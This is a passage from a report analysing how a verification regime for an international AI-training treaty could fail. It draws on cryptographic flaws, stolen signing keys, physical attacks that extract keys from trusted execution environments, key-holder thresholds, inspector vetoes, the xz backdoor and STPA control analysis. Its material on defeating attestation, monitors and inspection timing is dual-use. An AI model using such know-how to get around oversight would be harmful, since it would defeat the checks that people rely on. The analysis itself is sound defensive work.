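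If the shared library in the example design also generates the keys for the chips, taps and sensors, a flaw G that makes those keys guessable would let the Prover forge chip reports and sensor readings. If a guarded cable carries the taps' fingerprints directly to the Verifier, the taps need no key, and the Prover has to combine G with an attack on the taps, the trusted cluster or the inspectors. If the fingerprints instead travel over the Prover's network, protected only by a signature, the Prover can replace them with forgeries, and {G} is a single point of failure.

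A detailed enough dependency map would have shown the shared library in both cases, though not that the library was faulty. For ROCA, the map would have had to include the software inside purchased chips, because other manufacturers built Infineon's chips into their own products. For Debian, it would have had to distinguish Debian's version of OpenSSL from everyone else's.

The Verifier could have detected both flaws by collecting public keys. With only 294,912 possible keys, all equally likely, there is an even chance that at least two devices in a group of 640 have the same key. Among 10,000 devices, about 170 pairs would match. ROCA produced no duplicates, but Nemec and colleagues discovered it by examining many keys, without taking a chip apart. They also published a quick test for it.

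### A chip that leaks its key while signing

Nemec and colleagues suggested replacing RSA with elliptic-curve cryptography as one workaround, since they had found no fault in how the library generated elliptic-curve keys. Seven years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that Infineon's library could leak an elliptic-curve key whenever a chip used it to sign. The duration of one step in the calculation depends on a secret number, so an attacker who measures the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes can recover the key. A Verifier that had avoided the RSA flaw by changing algorithms on the same chips would still have been exposed to this one.

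NinjaLab, the firm where Roche works, says the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. If each evaluation had had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 per cent. Either each evaluation had a much smaller chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluators tended to miss the same things. An analyst should therefore not count 80 certificates as 80 separate pieces of evidence.

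Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a popular login token, and found the same weakness in newer Infineon security chips. The weakness also affected the YubiHSM 2, which stores other systems' keys, according to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*.

In the example design, EUCLEAK could affect any layer that signs with one of these chips, but the attacker has to get close to each device with expensive equipment. If each secret visit carries a 1 per cent risk of exposure, copying the keys of 100 sensors carries a 63 per cent risk. ROCA needed no visits, so it would have been much more useful to a Prover that had to stay hidden. This advantage would be smaller against a key-storage device that holds one root key, because EUCLEAK would then need only a single visit.

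The map would have shown the same chip maker in several devices. That dependency might still have looked safe, because the analyst would probably have rated a component with so many certificates as unlikely to fail.

### A stolen key that opened too many doors

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge tokens, the signed messages that prove a user has logged in. The group read email at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft".

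Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. No alarm warned anyone that an active key was too old.

The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun listing the keys for its consumer and business systems in one place, and some of the software that checked tokens did not distinguish between them. The key therefore worked for essentially any account on Microsoft's email service.

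The State Department detected the intrusion using a log that Microsoft offered only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the theft but still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key when the Board finished its review nine months later. Until a vendor knows how a thief got a key, it cannot be sure that the replacement is safe.

The closest event in the example design is R, the theft of the vendor's root key, which defeats only attestation. The Microsoft case shows how R could defeat more than attestation. Suppose the vendor also makes the taps' processors and certifies them with a separate key. If the Verifier's software accepts any key on the vendor's list, a thief with the chips' root key can also impersonate the taps.

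A map based on design documents would have missed this mistake, because the documents would show two separate keys and the mistake was in the software that checked them. The Verifier can look for such mistakes by giving each device's checking software a message signed with the wrong key and confirming that the software rejects it.

### Attestation keys taken from servers

Cloud companies and AI developers increasingly use trusted execution environments. These are isolated areas of a processor whose memory stays encrypted, so even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. The processor hashes the software that starts inside and signs the hash with an attestation key. A customer, or a treaty's Verifier, can then check remotely what is running.

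In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat this protection. Three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, place a small device between a processor and its memory. The first two work on an older type of memory, and TEE.fail also works on the current type, DDR5. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker also has to control the machine's operating system, but a Prover already controls both that and the building.

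The result matters for AI because Nvidia's chips rely partly on the main processor beside them. That processor's protected environment collects the AI chip's attestation report and can bundle it with its own. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with keys from the main processor could run AI workloads without the protections that Nvidia's system promises. A Verifier that relied on these attestation reports could accept one that doesn't match what the machine is doing.

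Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the makers of trusted hardware originally designed it mainly to stop malicious software, and that cameras and locked cages normally deter physical attacks. This approach is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the company to guard its building, but not for verifying a treaty. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a supplier's claim that such hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access", which the 2025 research contradicts.

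The dependency table for the example design listed the root key, the firmware and the library as dependencies of attestation, but omitted the main processor. Theft of the main processor's attestation key (H) defeats attestation, so it adds three minimal cut sets: {H, C}, {H, I} and {H, T, D}. An analyst who followed an attestation report from the AI chip to the Verifier would have found the dependency on the main processor without knowing about any attack.

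If the trusted cluster also relied on these environments, the same weakness could defeat all three layers. Gloria Z describes proposals in which an auditor reruns declared work inside such environments. Guards from both sides would make the cluster harder to reach, and the Verifier could refuse reports from any machine not on an agreed list. Without that list, the Prover could extract a key from a server it had bought elsewhere and use it to impersonate a server in the cluster.

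Some attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. In February 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, their lowest-level software. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode without stealing AMD's key. In the example design, this would count as subverted firmware (event F) in the main processor.

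### Where trusted execution environments could still help

Gloria Z wrote the analysis during a fellowship at MIRI, though it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. It is unusually useful because it distinguishes problems that need more engineering from those without an agreed solution:

- Software bugs, physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing or power use) are numerous, but Gloria Z expects years of testing and repair to reduce them.
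- Open chip designs and fully reproducible software are possible, but companies would have to make a substantial effort to adopt them.
- Nobody has a settled way to prove that the reports cover all the computing at a site, or to avoid trusting the vendors that create and certify the chips' keys.

An accurate report covers only the environment that issued it, so the same machine could run a different model in a second, unmonitored environment. Gloria Z considers a site with 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, where 1 per cent of the computing goes unreported. The unreported computing amounts to 10¹⁷ operations a second and would reach the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 116 days. Power readings, network data and random tests would have to reveal it.

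Gloria Z still defends these environments for checking how companies handle requests to their models. An auditor could confirm, without reading users' conversations, that every request passed through agreed safety filters. Companies already build such systems to prove to customers that their data stays private, so an auditor could reuse much of that work.

This argument is good for domestic oversight, where a company would risk fines or a scandal if it tampered with its own servers, but it is weaker for a treaty. Years of testing won't make existing servers resistant to physical attack if the manufacturers don't intend to fix the problem, and a state has more to gain than a company from attacking them. In the example design, trusted execution environments could provide extra evidence for attestation, but the trusted cluster should not depend on them.

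### Cheaper attacks on old keys

In September 2026, the record for factoring an RSA number rose twice in 16 days, first to 862 bits and then to 896. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, factored the larger number with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The work ran on idle AI chips, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The work needed for the best general factoring method grows roughly as

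exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where N is the number to factor. By this formula, a 1024-bit key is only about 30 times as hard to factor as the 896-bit number, whereas a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard. McPherrin (2026), in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, knows of nobody who has factored a 1024-bit key, but thinks it possible for a government or another organisation with many computers. The Prover in an AI treaty is just such an organisation.

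AI systems have also improved the attack methods. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Forgery is a separate threat because it does not require factoring the key first. One forged signature on a firmware update could be enough, however well the vendor guards its key.

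A fixed key grows weaker as computers improve. The web retired 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago. McPherrin used a desktop computer to factor two 512-bit root keys that the Netscape browser trusted in 1999. This was harmless because Netscape had removed them in 2002. But a power meter or network device may check its firmware with a key stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. If that key has 1024 bits, the Verifier has to replace the device.

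The dependency map would show this problem if it recorded each key's length and whether anyone can change the key. A forged firmware signature would defeat only the layer that uses the old key, unless a manufacturer had used the same key for both taps and sensors.

AI tools may find flaws in cryptographic libraries that human evaluators have missed. Gloria Z expects AI to both strengthen attackers and speed up repairs. A treaty device may benefit less from faster repairs than an ordinary server, because both sides have to approve and install each update.

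### Remedies and what they cost

Using separate libraries has limited the effect of flaws in any one of them. Keys generated by GnuPG and GNUTLS were unaffected by the Debian flaw, and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had replaced Infineon's library with its own four months before Roche published EUCLEAK. Yet the Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies use common libraries, because Microsoft's use of different ones made it harder to check tokens consistently and carry out repairs.

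Both recommendations can be right because attackers face different tasks. Someone who wants to enter a cloud system needs only one service that checks tokens badly, while a Prover in the example design has to defeat every layer.

| What the attacker needs | One shared library | Three separate libraries |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in any one service | 5% | 14.3% |
| A flaw in all three layers | 5% | 0.01% |

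A sensible rule is therefore to use a single library in each layer, with no two layers sharing the same one. The drawback is that engineers have to maintain, test and approve three libraries instead of one.

Threshold signatures make a root key harder to steal. Several parties hold shares of the key, and a minimum number of them can jointly produce an ordinary signature without assembling the whole key. If signing takes three of five shares, and a thief has an independent 5 per cent chance of stealing each, the chance of stealing enough to sign is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single whole key that is equally hard to steal. But any three holders can block an urgent update by refusing to sign, so the dependency map should include the holders too. Threshold signatures also do not stop an attacker from extracting keys from individual chips or factoring a root key that is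 too short.

The taps can avoid secret keys almost entirely by using only hashes. Each new hash includes the previous one, so changing the record later would break the chain. If both sides receive every hash immediately, nobody can rewrite the record by stealing or factoring a key. But a hash does not show which device produced it, so this approach depends on the guards and the cable to establish that. The taps may also need to mix a random number into each hash to stop the Verifier from testing guesses about the Prover's data. A flawed generator like Debian's would make that number guessable and could expose the data, although the record would still be hard to alter.

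Key rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful. The Board suggests replacing keys automatically, for example every month. This would have made Microsoft's 2016 key useless years before the intrusion. But a mistake during rotation can disable a monitoring system, and a manufacturer cannot rotate a key permanently built into a chip. Rotation also doesn't help if the new key comes from the same faulty generator, or if the attacker can extract it the same way as the old one.

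Another measure from the Board's list could help detect stolen root keys. Some cloud companies record every token they issue and reject any that are not in the record. A chip vendor could do the same with its certificates and give both sides a copy of the record. A thief with the root key could still sign a certificate for a chip that does not exist, but the Verifier would see that the certificate was missing from the record. The record would also need protection.

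Algorithms also need replacing. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks RSA's security, the US standards agency NIST has set dates to deprecate 2048-bit RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035, largely because of future quantum computers. Many of the replacements use lattice cryptography, which relies on a different mathematical problem. The site also links to a panel of cryptographers' initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography, so designers should not assume that one replacement will be enough.

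Equipment that has to last for decades should let both sides change its algorithms. In the meantime, each device could sign its records with two algorithms, so that a forger would have to break both. The second signature takes up more storage and adds code to inspect. Separate libraries should generate the two keys, because a faulty random number generator in a shared library could make both guessable.

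## People whose failure or absence defeats the system

Inspectors, the engineers who update firmware and whoever reads the alarms belong on the dependency map, along with the holders of a shared root key. For each role, an analyst can ask what the person could do alone, who would notice, and what happens if the person is unavailable. A bribed inspector may let a violation through, and a site may go unchecked for months if its inspector cannot get a visa.

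### Nine people to use one key

The internet's domain name system translates names into addresses. A signing key for its top level, the root zone, lets computers check that the answers they receive are genuine. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia, and uses it about four times a year in a ceremony that it streams online. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for an ordinary signing.

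| Role | Number present | What the role controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | The script, and a guard key that every deposit box needs |
| Internal witness | 2 | Entry to the secure rooms, which the administrator cannot enter without a witness |
| First safe controller | 1 | The combination of the safe that holds the signing devices |
| Second safe controller | 1 | The combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes |
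| System administrator | 1 | Repairs, and the codes that program the door and alarm systems |
| Crypto officer | 3 of 7 | A key to one deposit box |

The crypto officers are volunteers from outside the organisation. Each officer's box contains a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag, and three officers must insert their cards to activate the device. All the cards have the same PIN, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) prints, so the protection depends on controlling access to the cards.

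One person can do very little alone. Using the key secretly through the normal doors would take at least seven people: the system administrator, a witness, both safe controllers and three officers. However, the rule that nobody enters the secure rooms alone depends on door systems that the administrator can program, so an analyst should ask who reviews changes to those systems.

The administrator, a witness and the safe controllers could also bypass the officers by drilling open three boxes, but the officers would find the damage. Davies (2020) explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that "undetected access is what we are primarily designing against", because IANA can replace a key once it knows somebody has accessed it.

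### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff were fitting new locks to the safes. One lock accepted the combination, but its bolt did not move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the lock's anti-burglary features made the work harder. The ceremony took place four days late.

Two people know the combination of each safe, in case one of them is ill or forgets it, but this didn't help here because both depended on the same bolt. The delay did no harm because the ceremony was producing signatures for April onwards, which left about six weeks to spare. But the officers had travelled to California, and Davies recalls wondering whether the work would finish before they had to fly home, which could have left the ceremony short of people.

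The shortage came two months later with the pandemic. The officers live in different countries to make collusion harder, but Davies calls this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such a threat. Without another ceremony, signature checks would have started to fail in July, according to Domain Incite. IANA considered using the officers' credentials in their absence, but Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

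In the end, four of the seven officers sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles and took part by video, with the power to interrupt. Everyone in the room worked for IANA's operator or its parent, ICANN. They signed nine months of material instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again before February 2021.

This was a sensible response to an emergency, but for one day employees alone could carry out a procedure that normally required three outsiders, who watched on a screen. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still lets staff drill the boxes, on film, if the officers cannot come and time is short. An analyst should map the emergency procedure as well as the normal one, because a Prover that found the emergency procedure easier could try to cause the emergency.

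### Trading theft against loss

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n keyholders can use the key together, so k colluders can misuse it and n − k + 1 absences block all use. Raising k makes misuse harder, but fewer absences are then needed to block the key. With seven holders and k = 3, three colluders can misuse the key and five absences block it.

Suppose each of seven holders has an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when needed.

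| k | Colluders needed | Chance of misuse | Absences that block use | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 7 | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0006% | 3 | 2.6% |
| 7 | 7 | Under one in a billion | 1 | 52% |

IANA uses both middle rows. Three of seven officers activate the key for routine work, while rebuilding it from encrypted backups takes five of seven recovery shares. A separate group of volunteers keeps these shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places. The higher threshold for recovery makes sense because the shares are kept outside IANA's buildings and IANA rarely needs them. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share, so IANA should learn of most losses before it needs the shares.

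The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design schemes for splitting keys, divided the decryption key for its 2025 election among three trustees. Counting the votes required all three parts, so that two trustees could not collude to read the votes. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to annul the election, as Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It will now require two of the three parts, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025), so two colluding trustees could read the ballots in future.

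The figures in the table assume that holders fail independently, and the pandemic shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. A 2 per cent chance of an event that stops everyone travelling would raise the chance of a block with k = 3 from 0.02 per cent to about 2 per cent. Recruiting more holders who all have to fly would barely reduce that chance.

In a treaty, holders from the same state may also act together. Suppose the Prover and the Verifier each appoint three of seven holders and a neutral state appoints one. With k = 3, either side can sign alone. With k = 4, neither side can sign or block alone, but either can do both by winning over the neutral holder, who becomes the obvious person to bribe. Three neutral holders would be safer. With nine holders and k = 5, each side would have to win over two of the three neutrals to sign or to block.

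### Inspectors whom the host can refuse

A Prover may gain a great deal from keeping inspectors away, whereas nobody gains from keeping IANA's officers away. Under nuclear safeguards, states can generally veto the inspectors assigned to them, according to Khaleej Times, and in September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several. The IAEA (2023) said these inspectors had unique knowledge of enrichment and made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. A diplomat said that all the French and German team members had gone. Iran's foreign ministry called the step retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States and three European countries, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023).

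A host that chooses whom to refuse can do far more damage than chance would. If illness removed three people at random from a team of nine, the chance of losing the team's only three enrichment specialists would be 1 in 84, but a host with three vetoes could exclude them every time. A treaty that allows vetoes should therefore limit how many a state can use on people with the same skill. The Verifier should also train specialists of several nationalities, since a state may exclude a whole nationality at once.

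In June 2024, the IAEA's board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals (IAEA, 2025). That November, Iran agreed to consider four more experienced inspectors, which the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, welcomed (IAEA, 2024). Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. Some inspections at undamaged sites had resumed by November (TRT World, 2025).

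A year later, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's last known stock of near-weapons-grade uranium was 440.9 kilograms. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month but had not done so for 17 months, according to the Associated Press (2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*).

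The two sides disagree about the cause. Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, and its ambassador said that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The dependency map is the same whoever is right. Inspectors need the host's consent and a safe place to work, and losing either one stops the visits. Better equipment would not have changed this, because someone still has to service the cameras and check the seals.

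### The same inspector as a spy and as a target

The Prover has its own reasons to distrust inspectors. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which supervised Iraq's disarmament from 1991, relied heavily on experts lent by governments. Iraq accused some of them of spying and expelled the Americans for a time in 1997. In March 1999, the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used the commission's remote monitoring system, without its knowledge, to hide equipment that eavesdropped on Iraq's military. UNSCOM had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never went back. Its successor began inspections almost four years later, with staff employed directly by the UN.

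Iraq also obstructed inspectors because it had things to hide, so the spying only partly explains the breakdown. But the spying gave weight to an accusation that the inspectors' supporters had dismissed. It also harmed the Verifier, because one member state had used an international body's name and equipment without that body's knowledge.

The Prover fears that an inspector could carry secrets out, and the Verifier fears that the Prover could bribe, threaten or expel the inspector. Money can make both fears worse. Iran complained to the IAEA this autumn about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed the need for confidentiality. Such an offer could also tempt the agency's inspectors, even if it was aimed at Iranians.

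Arms-control practice offers a partial answer. Baker and colleagues note that host representatives have accompanied nuclear inspectors continuously for decades. For a trusted cluster, they suggest that someone the Prover trusts should control an outer room, watch the operators' screens and check people for storage devices as they leave. They concede that bribery could defeat these precautions, but say the Prover already accepts this risk in its own data centres.

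### Suppliers and the people who maintain their code

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. In 2020, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the American and West German intelligence services had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its machines so that they could read the messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the Americans stayed until 2018. Customers who chose a neutral supplier to avoid relying on a great power were therefore relying on the United States and Germany.

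A hardware bill of materials would have listed the correct manufacturer and country but not the owner. Interviewing the staff would have revealed little, because most did not know who the owner was. One engineer with suspicions fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines on his own initiative, and the company dismissed him in 1977 after American codebreakers complained that they could no longer read the traffic. A dependency map for a treaty needs separate nodes for each supplier's owners. If both sides examine the devices themselves, they have less need to trust the seller.

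The free compression software xz Utils, which is part of most Linux systems, was vulnerable because for years it relied on one volunteer, Lasse Collin, to maintain it. In 2022, several unidentified people complained on the project's mailing list about slow updates and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin replied that his ability to work on it was limited, partly by long-term mental health problems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful patches since 2021 and gradually gained the power to publish releases. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on affected servers.

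Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few stable versions. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public source repository. Rebuilding the program from the repository and comparing the results would have exposed a difference, but nobody had the job of doing that.

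Collin's exhaustion put the project at risk of losing him, and the usual remedy for that risk is to add a deputy. But if either of two maintainers can publish alone, the project has a 1-of-2 rule. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, adding the second raises the chance of a malicious release from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent. Requiring both to approve each release would cut it to 0.25 per cent, if they judged independently, but then either one could hold up an urgent repair. A project that depends on one tired person needs the extra help, so it cannot easily require both approvals.

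### Staffing the example design

The trees for the example design included one group of people, the inspection team (event I). Running the equipment takes several more.

| Role | What one person could do alone | Who would notice | If nobody is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap installer | Leave a cable without a tap, or fit an altered device | A second team that traces every cable | New servers run without taps |
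| Firmware maintainer | Put the same weakness in many devices | Anyone who rebuilds the firmware and compares it | Known flaws stay open |
| Trusted-cluster operator | Skip a check, or try to carry secrets out | The other side's supervisors and computers | Records wait unchecked |
| Alarm reader | Dismiss a genuine alarm | Nobody, unless the alarm also goes elsewhere | Alarms go unanswered |

Two of these roles could be new single points of failure. If one contractor updates the firmware of the chips, taps and sensors, one malicious engineer at that contractor could defeat all three layers. The library split would not help, because the engineer could alter both libraries. A single desk that receives the alarms from all three layers would be as dangerous as a single body that rules on them. Sending a copy of each alarm to a second desk in a different organisation is an easy fix.

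Alarm readers can also fail because they have too many alarms to examine. At the rate in Kimpson's experiment, a site with 1,000 current sensors would produce about 2,700 alarms a day. If each took five minutes to examine, the work would take 225 hours a day, or about 28 people on eight-hour shifts. Five people would have to dismiss most alarms unread, so a Prover would not need to bribe anyone to ignore them.

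### When a second person adds little

Two-person rules are the standard protection against one bad or careless individual. If each person misses a problem one time in ten, two people checking independently will both miss it one time in a hundred. But if, nine times in ten, the second person trusts the first instead of checking, the pair will miss it about nine times in a hundred, which is only slightly better than one person alone.

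A similar failure happened at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in August 2007. Crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several groups were supposed to verify the missiles along the way, but they skipped the checks or did only part of them. About 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the warheads were real.

Hospitals provide more systematic evidence. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses in a children's hospital that required two of them to check many drugs. In more than 90 per cent of these required checks, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and only about 1 per cent were independent. The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check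 a drug that did not require it. The nurses were looking for honest mistakes, so the study provides little evidence about bribery, but a Verifier can make its own checks more independent by having each inspector record a reading before seeing the other's.

Two inspectors with opposing interests are less likely to defer to each other. If each side supplies one, neither has much reason to cover for the other, which is the strongest argument for mixed-nationality teams. The drawback is deadlock, because either inspector can refuse to sign. Two inspectors from allied states would agree more easily but provide less protection, since one government might be able to influence both.

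### Rotation and a way to report colleagues

Rotating inspectors stops a Prover from cultivating the same two people for years, but whether it helps depends on how often the Prover needs a corrupt pair. Suppose 3 of 30 inspectors are corrupt and the Verifier picks two at random for each weekly visit. The probability that both are corrupt is 3/30 × 2/29, or about 0.7 per cent. A Prover that needs a corrupt pair every week for six months has no realistic chance of getting one each time. But if the Prover needs only one visit to plant an altered device, the chance that at least one of the 26 visits in those six months has a fully corrupt pair is about 16 per cent. With a permanent pair chosen at random, the chance would be only 0.7 per cent.

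Rotation therefore suits routine readings. Jobs that give someone a chance to alter equipment, such as opening a tap or replacing its firmware, need a larger team and a later check by different people. Frequent rotation also requires more specialists, who are scarce even before a host refuses any.

The Verifier's own staff need a whistleblower channel too. An inspector who suspects a colleague of taking money, or a technician who finds unexplained equipment in a monitoring cabinet, as UNSCOM's staff might have done, should be able to report it without going through the head of the team. If the report still ends up with the head of the team, the channel and the inspectors it is meant to check both depend on the same person. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing to be narrow in scope and confidential. Otherwise, the Prover could see a reward for reporting violations as an offer to buy its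 secrets. Both sides could agree in advance on what staff may report and on a joint panel to receive the reports. Panel members from each side could open a report independently, so that neither side can suppress it.

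## Analysing the regime as a control system instead of a set of parts

Suppose the current sensors in the example design detect secret training within seconds and an analyst confirms the alarm, but inspectors arrive more than two weeks later and find that the Prover has removed the evidence. Every device worked, and nobody stole a key or bribed an inspector. This would count as a success in the fault tree, because its top event is undetected training.

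System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to look for such problems. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it on the premise that losses can occur even when every component works as specified. Analysts treat safety as a control problem and examine which people or machines can give which orders, what information they act on, and when a normally sensible order would do harm.

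### Losses without a broken part

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were supposed to signal when it had landed, so that the software could shut down the engines. The sensors also produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another case, a car rental company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars were on a moving ferry, the device disabled them, and nobody could drive them off.

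People can also fail to act on good information. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, where company audits had identified serious risks but led to no intervention. The refinery also had faulty alarms and level sensors, so failed control was not the only problem, but better sensors would not have made managers act on the audits.

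An AI treaty could fail in the same way. A July 2026 objection to Plan A, the proposed US-China deal, is that evidence of a violation does not lead to enforcement by itself. Plan A would penalise cheating and make it hard to hide, but an official would still have to decide whether a mismatch in the chip count is a clerical error or the first sign of a secret project. The threat of punishment may deter a cheater without making that official any more willing to believe the evidence.

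Suppose an analyst passes on 90 per cent of genuine alarms, the inspectorate recommends an inspection for 90 per cent of those, and a political council agrees to 80 per cent of the recommendations. Then only about 65 per cent of genuine alarms (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8) lead to an inspection, however good the sensor is.

### From an alarm to an inspection

STPA has four steps. Analysts start by naming the losses, which are outcomes the parties cannot accept. In the treaty example, the losses include the Prover completing a large secret training run and an innocent state facing sanctions. Analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For example, "secret training continues after an alarm" is a hazard, while "the sensor breaks" is a possible cause of one. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards, because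 gaps are harder to see in a longer list.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which orders go down and information comes up. Here the sensor sends an alarm to the analyst, the analyst reports to the inspectorate, and the inspectorate makes a recommendation to the council. If the council orders an inspection, the inspectorate sends a team and the Prover is supposed to let it in.

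In the third step, analysts consider four ways each order could be unsafe. The table lists these for the council's order to inspect.

| Type | Unsafe action | Could a fault tree include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The council orders no inspection after a genuine alarm | Yes, as a basic event |
| Wrongly given | The council orders an inspection of an honest site because a tap's clock was wrong | Yes, in a separate tree for false accusations |
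| Mistimed | The council orders an inspection after the Prover could have moved the evidence | Yes, but the tree would not show how the delay built up |
| Wrong duration | The council ends the inspection before the team has traced every cable | Yes, as a basic event |

The seven-event tree omits all four because it stops at the alarm. If an analyst had defined the top event as training that the Verifier fails to confirm in time, the tree could have included three of them under an OR gate at the top. Each would then be a single point of failure, even after the designers had given attestation its own cryptographic library. With that library, the chance that secret training escaped detection was 0.021. If 35 per cent of genuine alarms lead to no inspection, the chance that it escapes inspection is 0.021 + 0.979 × 0.35, or about 0.36. Repeated alarms would lower this chance, unless the council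 dismissed all of them for the same reason.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This means any unsafe order fits one of them, but analysts can still overlook a situation in which an order is unsafe.

### How reasonable deadlines add up

The mistimed inspection is the hardest of the four to represent in a fault tree, because it can happen without any failure. Suppose the analyst has two days to confirm an alarm and then asks the Prover for an explanation. The inspectorate has five days to study the case. The council meets every two weeks, so the recommendation waits seven days on average, and the inspectors need three days to travel. They arrive on day 17, 15 days after the Prover was warned. If the Prover needs ten days to remove the equipment it used, it escapes even though everyone met their deadline.

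A faster sensor would save only seconds. More frequent council meetings would help, but changing who can act may be better. Leveson and Thomas compare a chain of command with letting several people each stop a dangerous operation. The second arrangement is quicker, although each person may assume that somebody else will act. The treaty could let the inspectorate order the Prover to leave the site untouched while the council decides whether to inspect. If that order went out with the request for an explanation, and guards were there to enforce it, the warning would be much less useful to the Prover. The network taps already have similar protection, because the Prover cannot change hashes that the Verifier holds.

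Speed also raises the risk of acting on a false alarm, because a council that decides within a day has less time to find out that a clock was wrong. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Preserving evidence is a good first response because it does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false.

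### Explaining the unsafe action

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. Leveson and Thomas give four general causes, which can all explain a late inspection:

- The decision-maker is out of action. The council cannot meet because of a pandemic.
- The decision rule is bad. The council may consider a case only after a second alarm.
- Somebody else gives a harmful instruction. A government tells its delegate to delay the vote.
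- The decision-maker has a false picture of the situation. The analyst writes that the Prover has "provided an explanation", and the council takes this to mean that the analyst accepted it.

Analysts also have to consider orders that nobody carries out. The council might act in time, but the Prover could refuse visas, as states can with nuclear inspectors, or send the team to the wrong building.

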